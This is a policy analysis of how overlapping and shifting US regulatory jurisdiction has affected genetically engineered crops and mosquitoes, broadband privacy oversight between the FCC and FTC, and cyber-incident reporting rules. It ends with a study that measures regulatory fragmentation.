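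**USDA** reviewed the maize first. Monsanto's scientists had shot the gene into maize cells on microscopic gold beads rather than using a bacterium to carry it, but the maize was still a regulated article because it contained DNA from two organisms on the pest list. The DNA that switched the gene on came from a cauliflower virus, and the DNA that marked its end came from a bacterium that infects plants. USDA approved seven field releases between 1992 and 1996. In January 1996 Monsanto petitioned for "non-regulated status", arguing that the maize was no more likely to be a plant pest than ordinary maize. USDA agreed eight weeks later. The decision was quick partly because officials had approved a very similar line the previous August. Once the petition was granted, USDA had no special oversight of the crop.

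EPA reviewed the insect-killing protein as a pesticide. Its statute requires officials to weigh risks to people and the environment against economic and social benefits. They considered toxicity tests on laboratory animals and the danger to insects that were not pests. EPA registered the protein for sale in 1996, exempted it from limits on pesticide residues in food, and set the registration to expire in 2001 so that officials would have to review it again.

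**FDA** dealt with the maize as food, apart from the pesticidal protein. Monsanto sent a summary of its own safety assessment in June 1996, and in September an FDA official replied that the agency had "no further questions", which was not a formal approval. The letter, *Biotechnology Consultation Agency Response Letter BNF No. 000034* (Rulis, 1996), presents the finding that the maize was not materially different from other maize as Monsanto's conclusion, and reminds the company that it is responsible for selling safe food.

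| Agency | Trigger | Question | Result in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | DNA from listed plant pests | Is the maize more likely than ordinary maize to be a plant pest? | Non-regulated status |
| EPA | A substance intended to kill insects | Are the protein's risks unreasonable, given its benefits? | Registration for a limited time |
| FDA | Use as food and feed | Does the company's assessment leave any safety issue open? | No further questions |

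The reviews partly duplicated one another. USDA and EPA both considered harm to insects other than pests, because a general environmental law required USDA to look beyond plant health. Their staff consulted case by case and held no regular joint meetings. Rules on confidential business information sometimes kept them from freely exchanging data.

Even so, all three agencies finished within nine months of Monsanto's petition to USDA, judging by the date on FDA's letter. (The White House study says the FDA consultation ended in 1997.) Duplication created some extra paperwork for Monsanto, but it does not seem to have delayed the crop much, because the reviews ran at the same time and each agency knew its own part.

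### The papaya and the mosquito

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to study biotechnology's importance for defence. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, published in January 2026, uses the Rainbow papaya to show how well the system can work and Oxitec's mosquito to show how badly.

Hawaii's papaya farms were losing their trees to ringspot virus. Developers who had engineered a papaya tree to resist the virus applied for USDA field trials in 1991. The trials ran from 1992 to 1995, and USDA, EPA and FDA reviewed the fruit in 1996 and 1997. Farmers could plant the papaya commercially in 1998, and it is still grown in Hawaii.

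The mosquito took a different route:

| Years | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | USDA | Oxitec applied for a field trial and eventually learned that it should go to FDA |
| 2011–16 | FDA | Officials assessed one proposed trial in the Florida Keys |
| 2016–18 | FDA, then EPA | FDA ceded products that reduce mosquito numbers to EPA in October 2017 |
| 2018–20 | EPA | Oxitec applied for a trial permit and received it |
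| 2021–24 | EPA | Oxitec ran trials in Florida |
| From 2024 | EPA | Oxitec applied to sell the mosquito nationwide |

Brazilian regulators began reviewing Oxitec's engineered mosquito in 2011 and approved its commercial sale in 2020. NSCEB credits it with reducing dengue-spreading mosquitoes there by 90 per cent. In the United States, it still had no full approval in January 2026. *États-Unis : Oxitec demande une autorisation pour son moustique OGM* (Noisette, 2024) reports that Oxitec withdrew planned trials in Texas and California before applying for national registration in June 2024. In May 2026, EPA (2026) responded to online rumours of a new approval by stating that the trial permit had expired in 2024 and that nobody was authorised to release engineered mosquitoes in the country. That September, *Mosquitoes are a choice* (Rosen, 2026) still described the technology as stuck in "regulatory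 limbo".

The two changes of jurisdiction explain only part of the delay that NSCEB blames on them. By NSCEB's own dates, they account for at most three and a half years out of more than 16. The 18 months at USDA were almost entirely wasted, and some of the two years between FDA's finding in 2016 and the application to EPA in 2018 were probably wasted too.

The harm from the second transfer depends largely on how much of FDA's five-year review it made useless, which is hard to tell. FDA had reviewed the strain OX513A, whose offspring of both sexes die. By 2020 Oxitec was asking EPA about a newer strain, OX5034, in which only the daughters die and the sons pass the gene on for several generations. A new strain would have needed a new assessment even if FDA had kept jurisdiction. FDA's finding also covered only one trial at one site, so Oxitec was never close to commercial approval under drug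 law.

Local opposition also played some part. In November 2016 residents of Key Haven, the suburb where Oxitec planned its first Florida trial, voted against it in a non-binding referendum, although voters in the surrounding county were in favour. Oxitec did not go ahead there. Opponents had less effect on EPA. When EPA granted the 2020 permit, Barry Wray, an activist in the Keys, told WHYY's *Will genetic modification help control mosquitoes* that officials had "rubber-stamped a technology". The Capitolist reported that Oxitec's request to extend the trials drew 12,691 comments and wide opposition. EPA approved the request about seven months after the company applied.

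Most of the remaining time was spent on reviews and trials that involved one agency at a time. FDA spent about five years on one trial. EPA then required field data, with weekly sampling to see how well the mosquitoes worked and whether the engineered gene disappeared from the wild population. The national application had been with EPA for almost two years when the agency issued its statement in May 2026. NSCEB does not say how much of this time was due to ordinary caution, understaffing, or waiting for the company. Brazil also took nine years, though it had far more dengue and so more reason to hurry.

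The papaya had three regulators at once, while the mosquito had one at a time, and its review twice had to start again with another. The mosquito's case was closer to exclusive jurisdiction that kept moving between agencies than to overlapping jurisdiction, so comparing it with the papaya does not show that three agencies are slower than one.

The delay may have harmed public health. The United States recorded almost 4,000 dengue cases in 2024, up from a yearly average of about 830 over the previous decade, though Rosen notes that most infections have historically come from abroad. Three Florida counties declared emergencies over locally acquired dengue in September 2026, after a woman infected there died (Adalja (2026), in *The Mosquito Man Was Right*). In two trials, sustained releases of Oxitec's mosquitoes cut wild populations by about 80 per cent in the Cayman Islands and 95 per cent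 in Brazil.

These figures measure mosquito numbers, not dengue cases, though fewer mosquitoes should mean less dengue. The campaign group Friends of the Earth objected to the American trials because no public data showed that the releases reduced disease. The agencies' division of jurisdiction made the question of whether they did less pressing, because EPA regulated Oxitec's mosquito as a means of reducing mosquito numbers. If the company had claimed to prevent dengue, FDA would have had to judge whether the mosquito did so.

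### StarLink maize

StarLink maize caused the opposite problem, because it reached people who were never supposed to eat it. Like MON810, it produced a Bt protein, but its protein, Cry9C, was a different one. Cry9C survived cooking and broke down slowly in simulated digestion. Both properties are more common in proteins that cause allergies, and tests did not settle whether Cry9C was an allergen.

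In 1997 the company that then owned StarLink maize asked EPA to register it only for animal feed and industrial uses. EPA agreed in 1998 and told the company to keep the maize out of human food. The Congressional Research Service's *StarLink™ Corn Controversy* calls this a "split registration" and says such registrations were common for conventional chemical pesticides.

The practice makes sense for chemicals, because a farmer can spray a field grown for animal feed and leave the next field alone. But maize pollen travels on the wind, and American farmers sell most of their grain into a bulk supply, where elevators and mills mix the harvests of many farms. Farmers planted fewer than 10,000 acres of StarLink in 1998 and almost 250,000 in 1999, according to the University of Hawaii's *GMOs and Human Health III*.

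In September 2000 testers found StarLink genes in taco shells, which led to huge recalls (Federation of American Scientists, *StarLink Corn*). Aventis, which by then owned the product, announced on 29 September that it would not sell the seed the next year, and it cancelled the registration on 12 October (Aventis 2000). The Centers for Disease Control later examined blood from people who had reported reactions and found no sign that they were allergic to Cry9C. As far as anyone knows, StarLink did more damage to the grain trade than to people's health. EPA could not have known that in 1998, so it barred the maize from food.

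EPA has since said that it will not approve such crops for feed unless it also approves them for human food. That prevents this particular failure from recurring, but Pew Charitable Trusts saw a wider weakness in how EPA, FDA and USDA check that companies and farmers obey the conditions of an approval. EPA had set the condition but left it to the company to keep a quarter of a million acres of maize separate from the rest of the harvest. FDA was responsible for the safety of most food but had not approved the crop, and USDA's oversight of an engineered plant ends once the plant has non-regulated status.

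Divided authority explains some of this failure. A single agency that approved crops and inspected food would have had more reason to ask how the grain would stay separate. But EPA could have asked that too, and it had the power to refuse the registration. Its officials applied their routine for chemicals to a plant that reproduced. The Coordinated Framework had praised existing laws as familiar to industry and regulators, but in this case that familiarity contributed to the failure.

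### The fight over farm animals

FDA gave up authority over the mosquito willingly. When USDA tried to take over engineered livestock, FDA resisted.

In December 2020 USDA proposed to regulate cattle, pigs, sheep, goats, poultry and some other farm animals genetically engineered for agricultural uses such as food. FDA would have kept authority over those engineered for medical purposes. The proposal had practical appeal because USDA already monitors animal disease and inspects meat, and livestock producers had long complained that the drug approval process was poorly suited to heritable changes in livestock.

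In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the agriculture secretary and a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, signed a memorandum of understanding to make the transfer. FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, did not sign, and said publicly that his agency did not support the agreement and would not abandon its responsibility for public health. The Biden administration did not carry out the transfer. FDA continued to treat altered animal DNA as a drug, and in April 2025 it approved a pig edited to resist a serious respiratory virus.

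The memorandum could have been challenged even if Hahn had signed it. As the Seventh Circuit held in the dispute over mortgage options, agencies cannot change their statutory jurisdiction by agreement. USDA would have needed to show that its laws on livestock disease and meat inspection gave it enough authority over healthy engineered animals, and FDA would have needed to explain why the same DNA was no longer a drug.

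### The 2024 plan and the 2024 ruling

USDA, EPA and FDA cooperated better under President Biden, who ordered them in 2022 to identify gaps and ambiguities in the framework. They invited comments from developers and the public and received 88, including a letter with more than 6,000 signatories. In May 2024 they published their *Plan for Regulatory Reform under the Coordinated Framework*.

Most of the plan is modest repairs. USDA would clarify an exemption for plants whose pesticidal protein EPA had already registered, so that developers did not need permission twice. USDA and EPA would align their requirements for small field trials. All three agencies would improve how they shared information about engineered microbes. Nearly 40 years after the framework was published, developers still needed help finding out which agency might regulate a product, and the agencies would study a web tool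 to tell them.

The plan also relied on SECURE, USDA's 2020 revision of its plant rule, which exempted plants with certain changes that a breeder could have made by conventional means. For other plants, the rule created a review that focused more on what the new trait did and less on whether the engineer had used DNA from a pest. This brought USDA closer to the product-based approach promised in the 1986 framework. EPA followed with a similar exemption for some plant-made pesticides in 2023.

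In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the USDA rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, holding that the department had not adequately justified it. USDA returned to its older regulations, under which a developer must petition for non-regulated status by showing that a plant is unlikely to be a greater pest risk than the unmodified version (The Daily Intake, *USDA Deregulates a Pest Resistant Genetically Engineered Corn Strain*, 2025). The ruling did not affect EPA's exemption, so the two agencies, which had been moving towards the same standard for similar plants, diverged again.

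A coordinated plan depends on separate rules that opponents can challenge one at a time. In this case, USDA had promised to speed up a review process, but seven months later that process no longer existed.

The first decisions under the older rules also show how slow a single agency can be. Bayer petitioned USDA in 2020 to deregulate an insect-resistant maize, MON 95379. USDA invited comments in early 2024 and granted the petition in October 2025, according to Seed World's *Corn Trait Wins USDA Deregulation* (2025). No dispute between agencies explains the five-year wait. Bayer wants to breed seed in the United States for farmers in South America and does not plan to sell the maize domestically. USDA had answered the petition for MON810 in eight weeks, though the two cases are not strictly comparable because the MON810 decision extended an earlier one.

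### Too many reviews, or reviews that are too weak?

NSCEB argues that the laws are too old and the agencies too poorly coordinated. It told Congress in April 2025 that companies need simple routes to market, and said in a January 2026 paper that developers can spend months or years finding out which process applies to them. Small firms suffer most. Agencies ask for the same data but rarely share it, and they review familiar products as thoroughly as new ones. Some new products, such as NSCEB's example of microbes engineered to extract minerals, have no clear route.

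Its paper lists 30 options. Those that bear most directly on divided authority are:

- **A coordination office.** A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House would convene the regulators, look for duplication and find out what was causing delays. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025 would create it.
- **A single point of entry.** For non-medical products, a developer would fill in one short form, learn which agency was in the lead, and submit one application with annexes specific to the product.
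- **Published agreements between agencies.** These would name a lead for each type of product, set deadlines and say how to resolve disagreements. Other agencies would defer to the lead. EPA, for example, could accept USDA's assessment of harm to insects that are not pests.
- **Reviews in proportion to risk.** Familiar products would be exempt or get a quick review, and agencies would keep close scrutiny for new ones.

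*A call for congressional action* argues that the failure of the 1980s committee is a reason to give the office a basis in law. It also supports the complaint about familiar products with figures from FDA, which held consultations on 81 insect-resistant and 99 herbicide-tolerant crops between 1995 and 2024 without simplifying the process much.

A single point of entry would probably have saved Oxitec its 18 months at USDA. It would have done less about the five years at FDA or the application now at EPA. The office might have made those agencies explain themselves, but the bills' supporters have not shown that this would have produced a decision.

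NSCEB treated the subject as a matter of national security and competition with China, and it listened closely to developers. Critics who start from public safety tend to find that the agencies require too little. In a 2020 newspaper article, reposted by GMWatch as *Before GM mosquitoes are released, we need a better EPA*, Natalie Kofler and Jennifer Kuzma objected that EPA staff and the developer had assessed the mosquito's risks "behind closed doors", and they called for an independent panel of outside experts. *Regulation of genetically engineered (GE) mosquitoes as a public health tool* examines FDA's earlier assessment and proposes the demanding standard that such work must reflect the conditions in which people will actually use the product.

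Uchtmann also questions whether USDA's practice of ending its oversight after approval is adequate, and whether farmers are sufficiently accountable for the conditions EPA attaches to insect-resistant crops. A forum of industry, farming and public-interest groups discussed such matters but could not reach a consensus on reform.

Brazil's quicker approval of the mosquito does not answer these critics, because a faster regulator may have asked fewer questions. They can also point to the Cayman Islands. *Scientific Standards and the Regulation of Genetically Modified Insects* reports a 2010 search of official websites there that found no regulatory documents on Oxitec's releases. A risk analysis became public in January 2011, more than a year after the releases began, and only because a member of the British House of Lords had asked about it.

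Applying old laws product by product can produce two reviews of one risk and no compulsory review of another. For MON810, a corn that makes its own insecticide, USDA and EPA both studied the effects on harmless insects, while FDA accepted the company's own conclusion about the rest of the plant. The imbalance is greater for a crop that tolerates weedkiller but makes no pesticide. EPA does not assess the plant, and its safety as food depends mainly on a consultation that the developer can skip.

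This makes some of NSCEB's proposals riskier than others. Sharing data and telling developers where to apply would pose little risk to safety. Asking EPA to defer to USDA would save work, but it would also remove a second review by an agency with a different mission. NSCEB also wants agencies to use conditional approvals more often. These let a company start selling a product with monitoring or restrictions on its use. EPA gave StarLink that kind of approval in 1998. If Congress encourages more of them, it will have to decide which agency checks that companies follow the conditions.

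## The internet: legal categories that switch regulators on and off

Between 2015 and 2018, authority over how American broadband companies treat their customers' data moved from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and back. The FCC tried to take it again in 2024 and lost in court. Congress ordered none of these transfers. Officials changed their minds about which legal category broadband belonged to, as they did with Oxitec's mosquito. But in the mosquito case FDA gave up only its own jurisdiction, while the FCC could remove another agency's.

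### The common-carrier exemption

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. A company that promises to keep its customers' data private and then sells that data risks an FTC lawsuit, whether it makes toys or runs a search engine. The law exempts some businesses that have their own regulators, including banks, airlines and "common carriers". Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, offer to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone who pays. They have special duties, such as charging reasonable prices and treating customers alike.

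The exemption dates from the FTC's creation in 1914. According to *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on how far the exemption extends, another commission already regulated railways and interstate telephone companies, and Congress wanted to keep the two agencies from conflicting. Congress moved telephones to the new FCC in 1934 and updated the exemption to match in 1938. It never usefully defined "common carrier", and the communications statute's definition is circular, describing one as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire".

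For broadband, the exemption depends on two categories in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" transmits whatever the customer sends without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information, and its provider is not a common carrier. Broadband has features of both, because it carries data between customers and websites but also lets customers retrieve what is stored there, and providers add services such as email. If the FCC classifies broadband as a telecommunications service, the FTC loses jurisdiction over it. Reclassifying it as an information service restores the FTC's jurisdiction and removes most of the FCC's own.

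The two agencies also have different powers. The FCC can write detailed rules in advance and propose fines, and Section 222 of the communications statute requires carriers to protect their customers' information. The FTC mostly sues after the conduct has occurred. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and its procedure for writing rules under its general ban is slow. But the FCC cannot seek refunds for customers, as the Ninth Circuit noted, and can penalise only conduct from the previous year. The FTC's advantage on refunds shrank in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain them through its usual court action.

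### How broadband changed category

In 2002 the FCC classified broadband over cable lines as an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider, challenged the decision because it wanted cable companies to share their lines, as common carriers must. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in 2005. The majority found the statute ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable, which was all that the *Chevron* doctrine required. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that claims not to offer delivery because it delivers only its own pizzas. The FCC soon extended the classification to broadband over phone lines and then to mobile broadband.

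In 2015 the FCC reversed itself and reclassified broadband providers as common carriers. Its main aim was to impose net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for priority. A court had struck down an earlier version of the rules because they imposed a common carrier's duties on companies that the FCC had classified as something else. Reclassification solved that problem, but it also ended the FTC's authority over broadband providers' privacy practices, which had little to do with net neutrality.

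The FCC then had to replace the oversight it had removed. Its existing privacy rules were written for telephone records, so at first it applied only the general duty in Section 222. In October 2016 it adopted broadband privacy rules that would have required providers to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive data, including location, health details and browsing history. Customers could have opted out of the use or sharing of less sensitive data.

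Providers complained that Google and Facebook collected much of the same browsing data under the FTC's looser approach. Supporters of the rules replied that people can avoid a website more easily than they can avoid their internet provider, which handles all their traffic. Both points had some merit. Encryption keeps providers from seeing much of what customers read, though providers can usually still see which sites they visit. Divided jurisdiction contributed to the dispute, because neither agency could have written one privacy rule for both kinds of company.

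Congress repealed the FCC's broadband privacy rules in spring 2017, before most of them had taken effect. It used the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it. Some members wanted one standard for providers and websites, but the repeal removed the stricter standard for providers without applying the looser website standard to them. Broadband remained in the telecommunications category, so the FTC still could not regulate it. For more than a year, the only federal privacy law aimed at broadband providers was the general duty in Section 222.

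The FCC voted in December 2017 to make broadband an information service again, and the change took effect in June 2018. Federal judges in Washington had upheld the 2015 classification as reasonable, and they upheld the reversal on the same ground, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*.

The FCC reversed itself a third time in April 2024, but the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, suspended the new order that summer and struck it down on 2 January 2025. The judges, who no longer deferred to the FCC after *Loper Bright*, held in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband providers offer "only an 'information service'" because their customers can retrieve information stored elsewhere. The court did not think *Brand X* had settled the question, though its conclusion fits what the majority said in that 2005 case, according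 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

The table shows which federal agency could police a broadband provider's use of customer data in each period. States could also enforce their own consumer laws.

| Period | Category of broadband | Agency | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to mid-2015 | Information service (cable from 2002, phone lines from 2005, mobile from 2007) | FTC | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct |
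| Mid-2015 to October 2016 | Telecommunications service | FCC | General duty to protect customer information |
| October 2016 to April 2017 | Telecommunications service | FCC | The general duty, plus privacy rules mostly not yet in force |
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Telecommunications service | FCC | The general duty alone |
| June 2018 to April 2024 | Information service | FTC | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct |
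| April 2024 to January 2025 | Information service in practice, because the court suspended the new order | FTC | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Since January 2025 | Information service | FTC | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct |

The FCC can no longer change broadband's legal category by itself unless another court disagrees with the Sixth Circuit, which may still happen. The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August the public-interest groups defending the order decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. One of their lawyers, Andrew Jay Schwartzman, expects to bring the question there in a later case because the ruling conflicts with those of two other appeals courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025).

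State net neutrality laws survived the ruling, and the industry is now worried about state regulation. In 2024 another appeals court had upheld a New York law requiring low-cost broadband plans for poor households, partly because the FCC had given up its own power to set broadband prices. In September 2026 a cable industry group argued that the FCC can stop states from regulating those prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. If the group is right, the FCC could block state regulation of broadband prices even though it has little power to regulate them itself.

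The FCC still polices the privacy of phone customers. News reports in 2018 revealed that people had abused location data mobile carriers had supplied to middlemen, and in 2024 the FCC fined four carriers a total of roughly $196 million. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure for imposing such fines in June 2026, reasoning that a carrier need not pay until the Justice Department has won a jury trial.

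A mobile company answers to the FCC for its call records and to the FTC for its browsing records, even if both come from the same phone. The Congressional Research Service suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay FCC penalties and wait to be sued. A third agency, the Justice Department, would then decide which cases to pursue.

### A phone company that sells other things

The exemption raises a second problem when a common carrier has other lines of business. It could cover the whole company because it is a carrier, or only the company's work as a carrier. Courts and agencies had mostly assumed the second reading until a dispute over iPhone data plans.

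AT&T Mobility once sold iPhone customers unlimited data for a flat monthly fee. It stopped offering the plan to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing ones keep it. From 2011, according to the FTC, it sharply slowed those customers' connections for the rest of the month after they had used a certain amount of data, even when the network was not busy. It warned some of them but did not explain how severe the slowdown would be. In 2014 the FTC sued, arguing that a plan with such limits was not unlimited.

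Mobile data was then classified as an information service, so AT&T was not acting as a common carrier when it sold the plan. But it also sold ordinary phone service, and it argued that this exempted the whole company from the FTC's authority. While the trial judge was considering that argument, the FCC reclassified broadband as a common carrier service. AT&T then argued that the FTC had also lost its power over what the company did before the change.

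In 2016 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges accepted the argument that the exemption depends on a company's status. The statute's wording gave this some support, because it exempts "common carriers", which sounds like a kind of company. In 1958 Congress rewrote a neighbouring exemption to cover meatpackers only "insofar as" another law applied to them. AT&T argued that Congress would have added the same words for carriers if it had wanted the same limit.

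The decision could have opened what the law firm behind WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Common Carrier Exemption* (2018) called a "large enforcement gap". Suppose a phone company also sells home security cameras and secretly sells the footage. Under the panel's reading, the FTC could not sue, because the seller is a common carrier. The FCC could not easily act either, because its power over carriers covers conduct connected with their communication services. The results for different products would be:

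| What the phone company sells | Status reading (2016) | Activity reading (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | FCC | FCC |
| Broadband classed as an information service | FCC, with limited powers | FTC, alongside the FCC's limited powers |
| Security cameras | Neither | FTC |
| A video website | Neither | FTC |

The FTC would still have regulated a rival that sold the same cameras without a phone service, so that rival would have had a reason to start one. Similarly, AIG's tiny savings bank had determined who supervised the whole group. Courts might have ruled that a token phone business wasn't enough to escape FTC oversight, but large companies such as AT&T didn't need one. They were already carriers and had expanded into entertainment and home security.

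The full court reheard the case and rejected the panel's reading in February 2018. Judge McKeown gave little weight to the meatpacking amendment, since a change made in 1958 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1914. She relied more on how people understood common carriers in 1914. Some transport companies also ran amusement parks, and the Supreme Court had recognised in 1912 that a carrier could have business outside its regulator's jurisdiction. The congressman who managed the FTC bill in the House had also said that a railway's non-carrier work should come under the FTC.

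Both agencies supported the activity reading. In a 2015 memorandum of understanding, they had recorded their view that the FTC could pursue a carrier's other activities. McKeown wrote that "two cops on the beat is nothing unusual". The agencies' view did not bind the court, but the court gave it some weight, and it was consistent with the older cases.

The court also held that reclassification applied only to later conduct. Otherwise the government could not have sought refunds for slowdowns that went back to 2011. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million, which the FTC used for refunds.

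The full court's ruling mattered beyond AT&T because the FCC was about to hand authority over broadband back to the FTC. Under the status reading, the FTC could not have used that authority over any provider that also sold phone service, as most of the largest did. The FCC would still have given up most of its own authority.

Under an activity test, someone must still decide which activity a practice belongs to. This is simple for cameras but harder for a single customer account that covers calls, broadband and television. The agencies can at least settle such cases between themselves, because under this test one of them usually has power to act.

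### One cyber attack, several reports

American companies attacked by hackers often face too many regulators. Agencies responsible for banking, energy, health and other fields each wrote their own rules on when a company must report an attack. In a September 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 reporting requirements in force across 22 federal agencies, with seven more expected, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the DHS official who led the work, said everybody was "desperate for some harmonization".

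The rules differ in what they cover as well as in how quickly a company must report. A large bank with publicly traded shares had to follow at least these two:

| | Bank regulators' rule (2021) | SEC rule (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | One that harms a computer system or its data and seriously disrupts the bank's operations, or is likely to | An unauthorised event that endangers a company's systems or data and that matters to investors |
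| Deadline | 36 hours after the bank determines that such an incident has happened | Four business days after the company decides that the incident matters to investors |
| Who receives the report | The bank's main federal regulator, in confidence | The public |

If a faulty software update shuts down the bank's payment system for two days, the bank must tell its regulator, because the first rule covers accidents. It probably owes no report under the SEC's rule, since nobody did anything unauthorised. If thieves quietly copy confidential files without interrupting any service, the bank may owe a report under the SEC's rule but not to its regulator. A ransomware attack that freezes the payment system could trigger both rules. If the bank identifies the disruption at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must tell its regulator by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If it decides on Wednesday that investors need to know, it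 has until the following Tuesday to tell them.

Some of this variety is sensible. A bank regulator needs early warning in case other banks are in danger, while investors need an account of what the attack will cost. A single deadline would be too late for the regulator or too early for investors. It is harder to justify making a company describe the same facts in different terms on each form while its staff are still trying to remove the intruders.

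DHS recommended a common form and a model definition of a reportable incident. But it proposed that agencies adopt the definition "wherever practicable", as quoted by TechTarget, and they could adapt it to their own sectors. Agencies could therefore keep their existing wording if they preferred it.

Congress had already tried to improve matters with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law created the council that produced the DHS report. It also required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, to write one broad reporting rule for essential industries. Covered companies would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA could then look for the same attacker across many industries, which no sector's regulator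 is well placed to do.

CISA proposed its incident-reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It postponed publication to May 2026 and then to September, after a lapse in DHS funding delayed meetings with industry (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

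The new rule could reduce duplicate reporting or add to it. The act lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only if CISA and that agency have agreed to share reports. Without such agreements, the company would have to file one more report than before. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)), but companies could not check this because the final text was not yet public.

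Meanwhile, other agencies have kept writing rules. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, describes a forthcoming requirement that government contractors report breaches, also within 72 hours. The matching deadline should help, but contractors will still need to know whether the two rules cover the same incidents and whether one report can satisfy both.

The broadband and cyber-reporting problems need different fixes. An exemption that excludes the FTC whenever the FCC has jurisdiction prevents duplication but can leave gaps. Gaps are less likely when cyber rules apply independently, but the overlapping rules create more paperwork. Congress could reduce that paperwork without taking authority from any agency if agencies accepted one another's reports.

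### Did light oversight help the internet grow?

Defenders of the American approach reply that this untidiness did little harm, because the internet flourished. Congress wrote in 1996 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and Judge Griffin quoted the line at the start of the Sixth Circuit's opinion. The industry groups that won the case predicted the ruling would bring "more investment, innovation, and competition" (NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC’s Title II Order*).

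The argument is most convincing for websites and online services. Someone starting a search engine or an online shop in the 1990s needed no licence, and the FTC intervened only if the business cheated people. Many early services failed, and requiring approval first would probably have stopped some that succeeded.

The argument is less convincing for the networks that carried the internet. Most people first went online over ordinary telephone lines owned by common carriers, which had to connect calls to any internet provider. The FCC also exempted those providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. The early internet therefore combined strict rules for the lines with light rules for the services that used them. This division worked partly because everyone knew where the boundary was.

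Advocates on both sides published figures on broadband providers' spending after 2015 and drew opposite conclusions about whether stricter rules discourage investment. The figures are weak evidence of what providers would have done under rules they believed would last. The stricter classification lasted only three years, and companies plan networks over much longer periods. After the 2016 election, they also had good reason to expect a reversal.

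Light regulation also does not require divided authority. A single agency could have applied the FTC's approach to both broadband providers and websites, which would have spared providers two changes of regulator. The industry groups have a reasonable case for lighter rules, but that case does not justify a system in which the rules could change after each presidential election.

Critics of the 2025 ruling worry more about the powers that went unused. The privacy group EPIC argues that the 2024 order would probably have stopped providers from selling location data without customers' consent (*Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs*, 2025). New America's Open Technology Institute, which supported the order, adds that the FCC lost authority to protect the security of broadband networks. The FTC can pursue a provider that deceives its customers about security, but it has no general responsibility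 for keeping the country's networks safe.

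## What several regulators cost and what they protect against

Companies that answer to several regulators often complain about the expense. The 45 federal rules on reporting cyber attacks suggest that the complaint has merit, but individual cases do not show how large the cost is across the economy. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) made the first systematic estimate, finding that listed American companies had higher costs, lower profits and slower growth when more federal agencies shared oversight of their business. Company accounts cannot show what a second regulator prevents, but an older body of theory addresses that question.

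### Measuring how divided a topic is

The researchers used the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where agencies publish their rules along with notices of hearings, approvals and enforcement actions. They ran the text from 1994 to 2019 through a program that groups words that tend to appear together, which produced 100 topics, such as endangered species, health insurance and investment companies. They then counted how many words each agency published on each topic each year.

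A topic's fragmentation, *F*, is one minus the sum of the agencies' squared shares (*s*) of those words:

*F* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Suppose the SEC publishes 100 words on a topic in one year and the Federal Reserve publishes 1,900, so that their shares are 5 and 95 per cent. The squares of those shares, 0.0025 and 0.9025, add up to 0.905, and subtracting that from one gives a fragmentation score of 0.095. If the shares are 25 and 75 per cent, the score is 0.375. A topic scores zero if one agency writes everything, and close to one if many agencies write equal amounts. In Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's working paper of December 2022, average scores ranged from 0.34 for investment companies to 0.95 for freedom of information.

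To measure how much this affected each company, the researchers ran the same program on companies' annual reports. If a company devotes 60 per cent of its report to a topic that scores 0.375 and 40 per cent to one that scores 0.095, its score is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.095, or 0.263. Real scores were much higher and closer together, mostly between 0.75 and 0.87. Banks were near the top, because their reports cover few topics but many agencies write about each one. Hospital companies were near the bottom.

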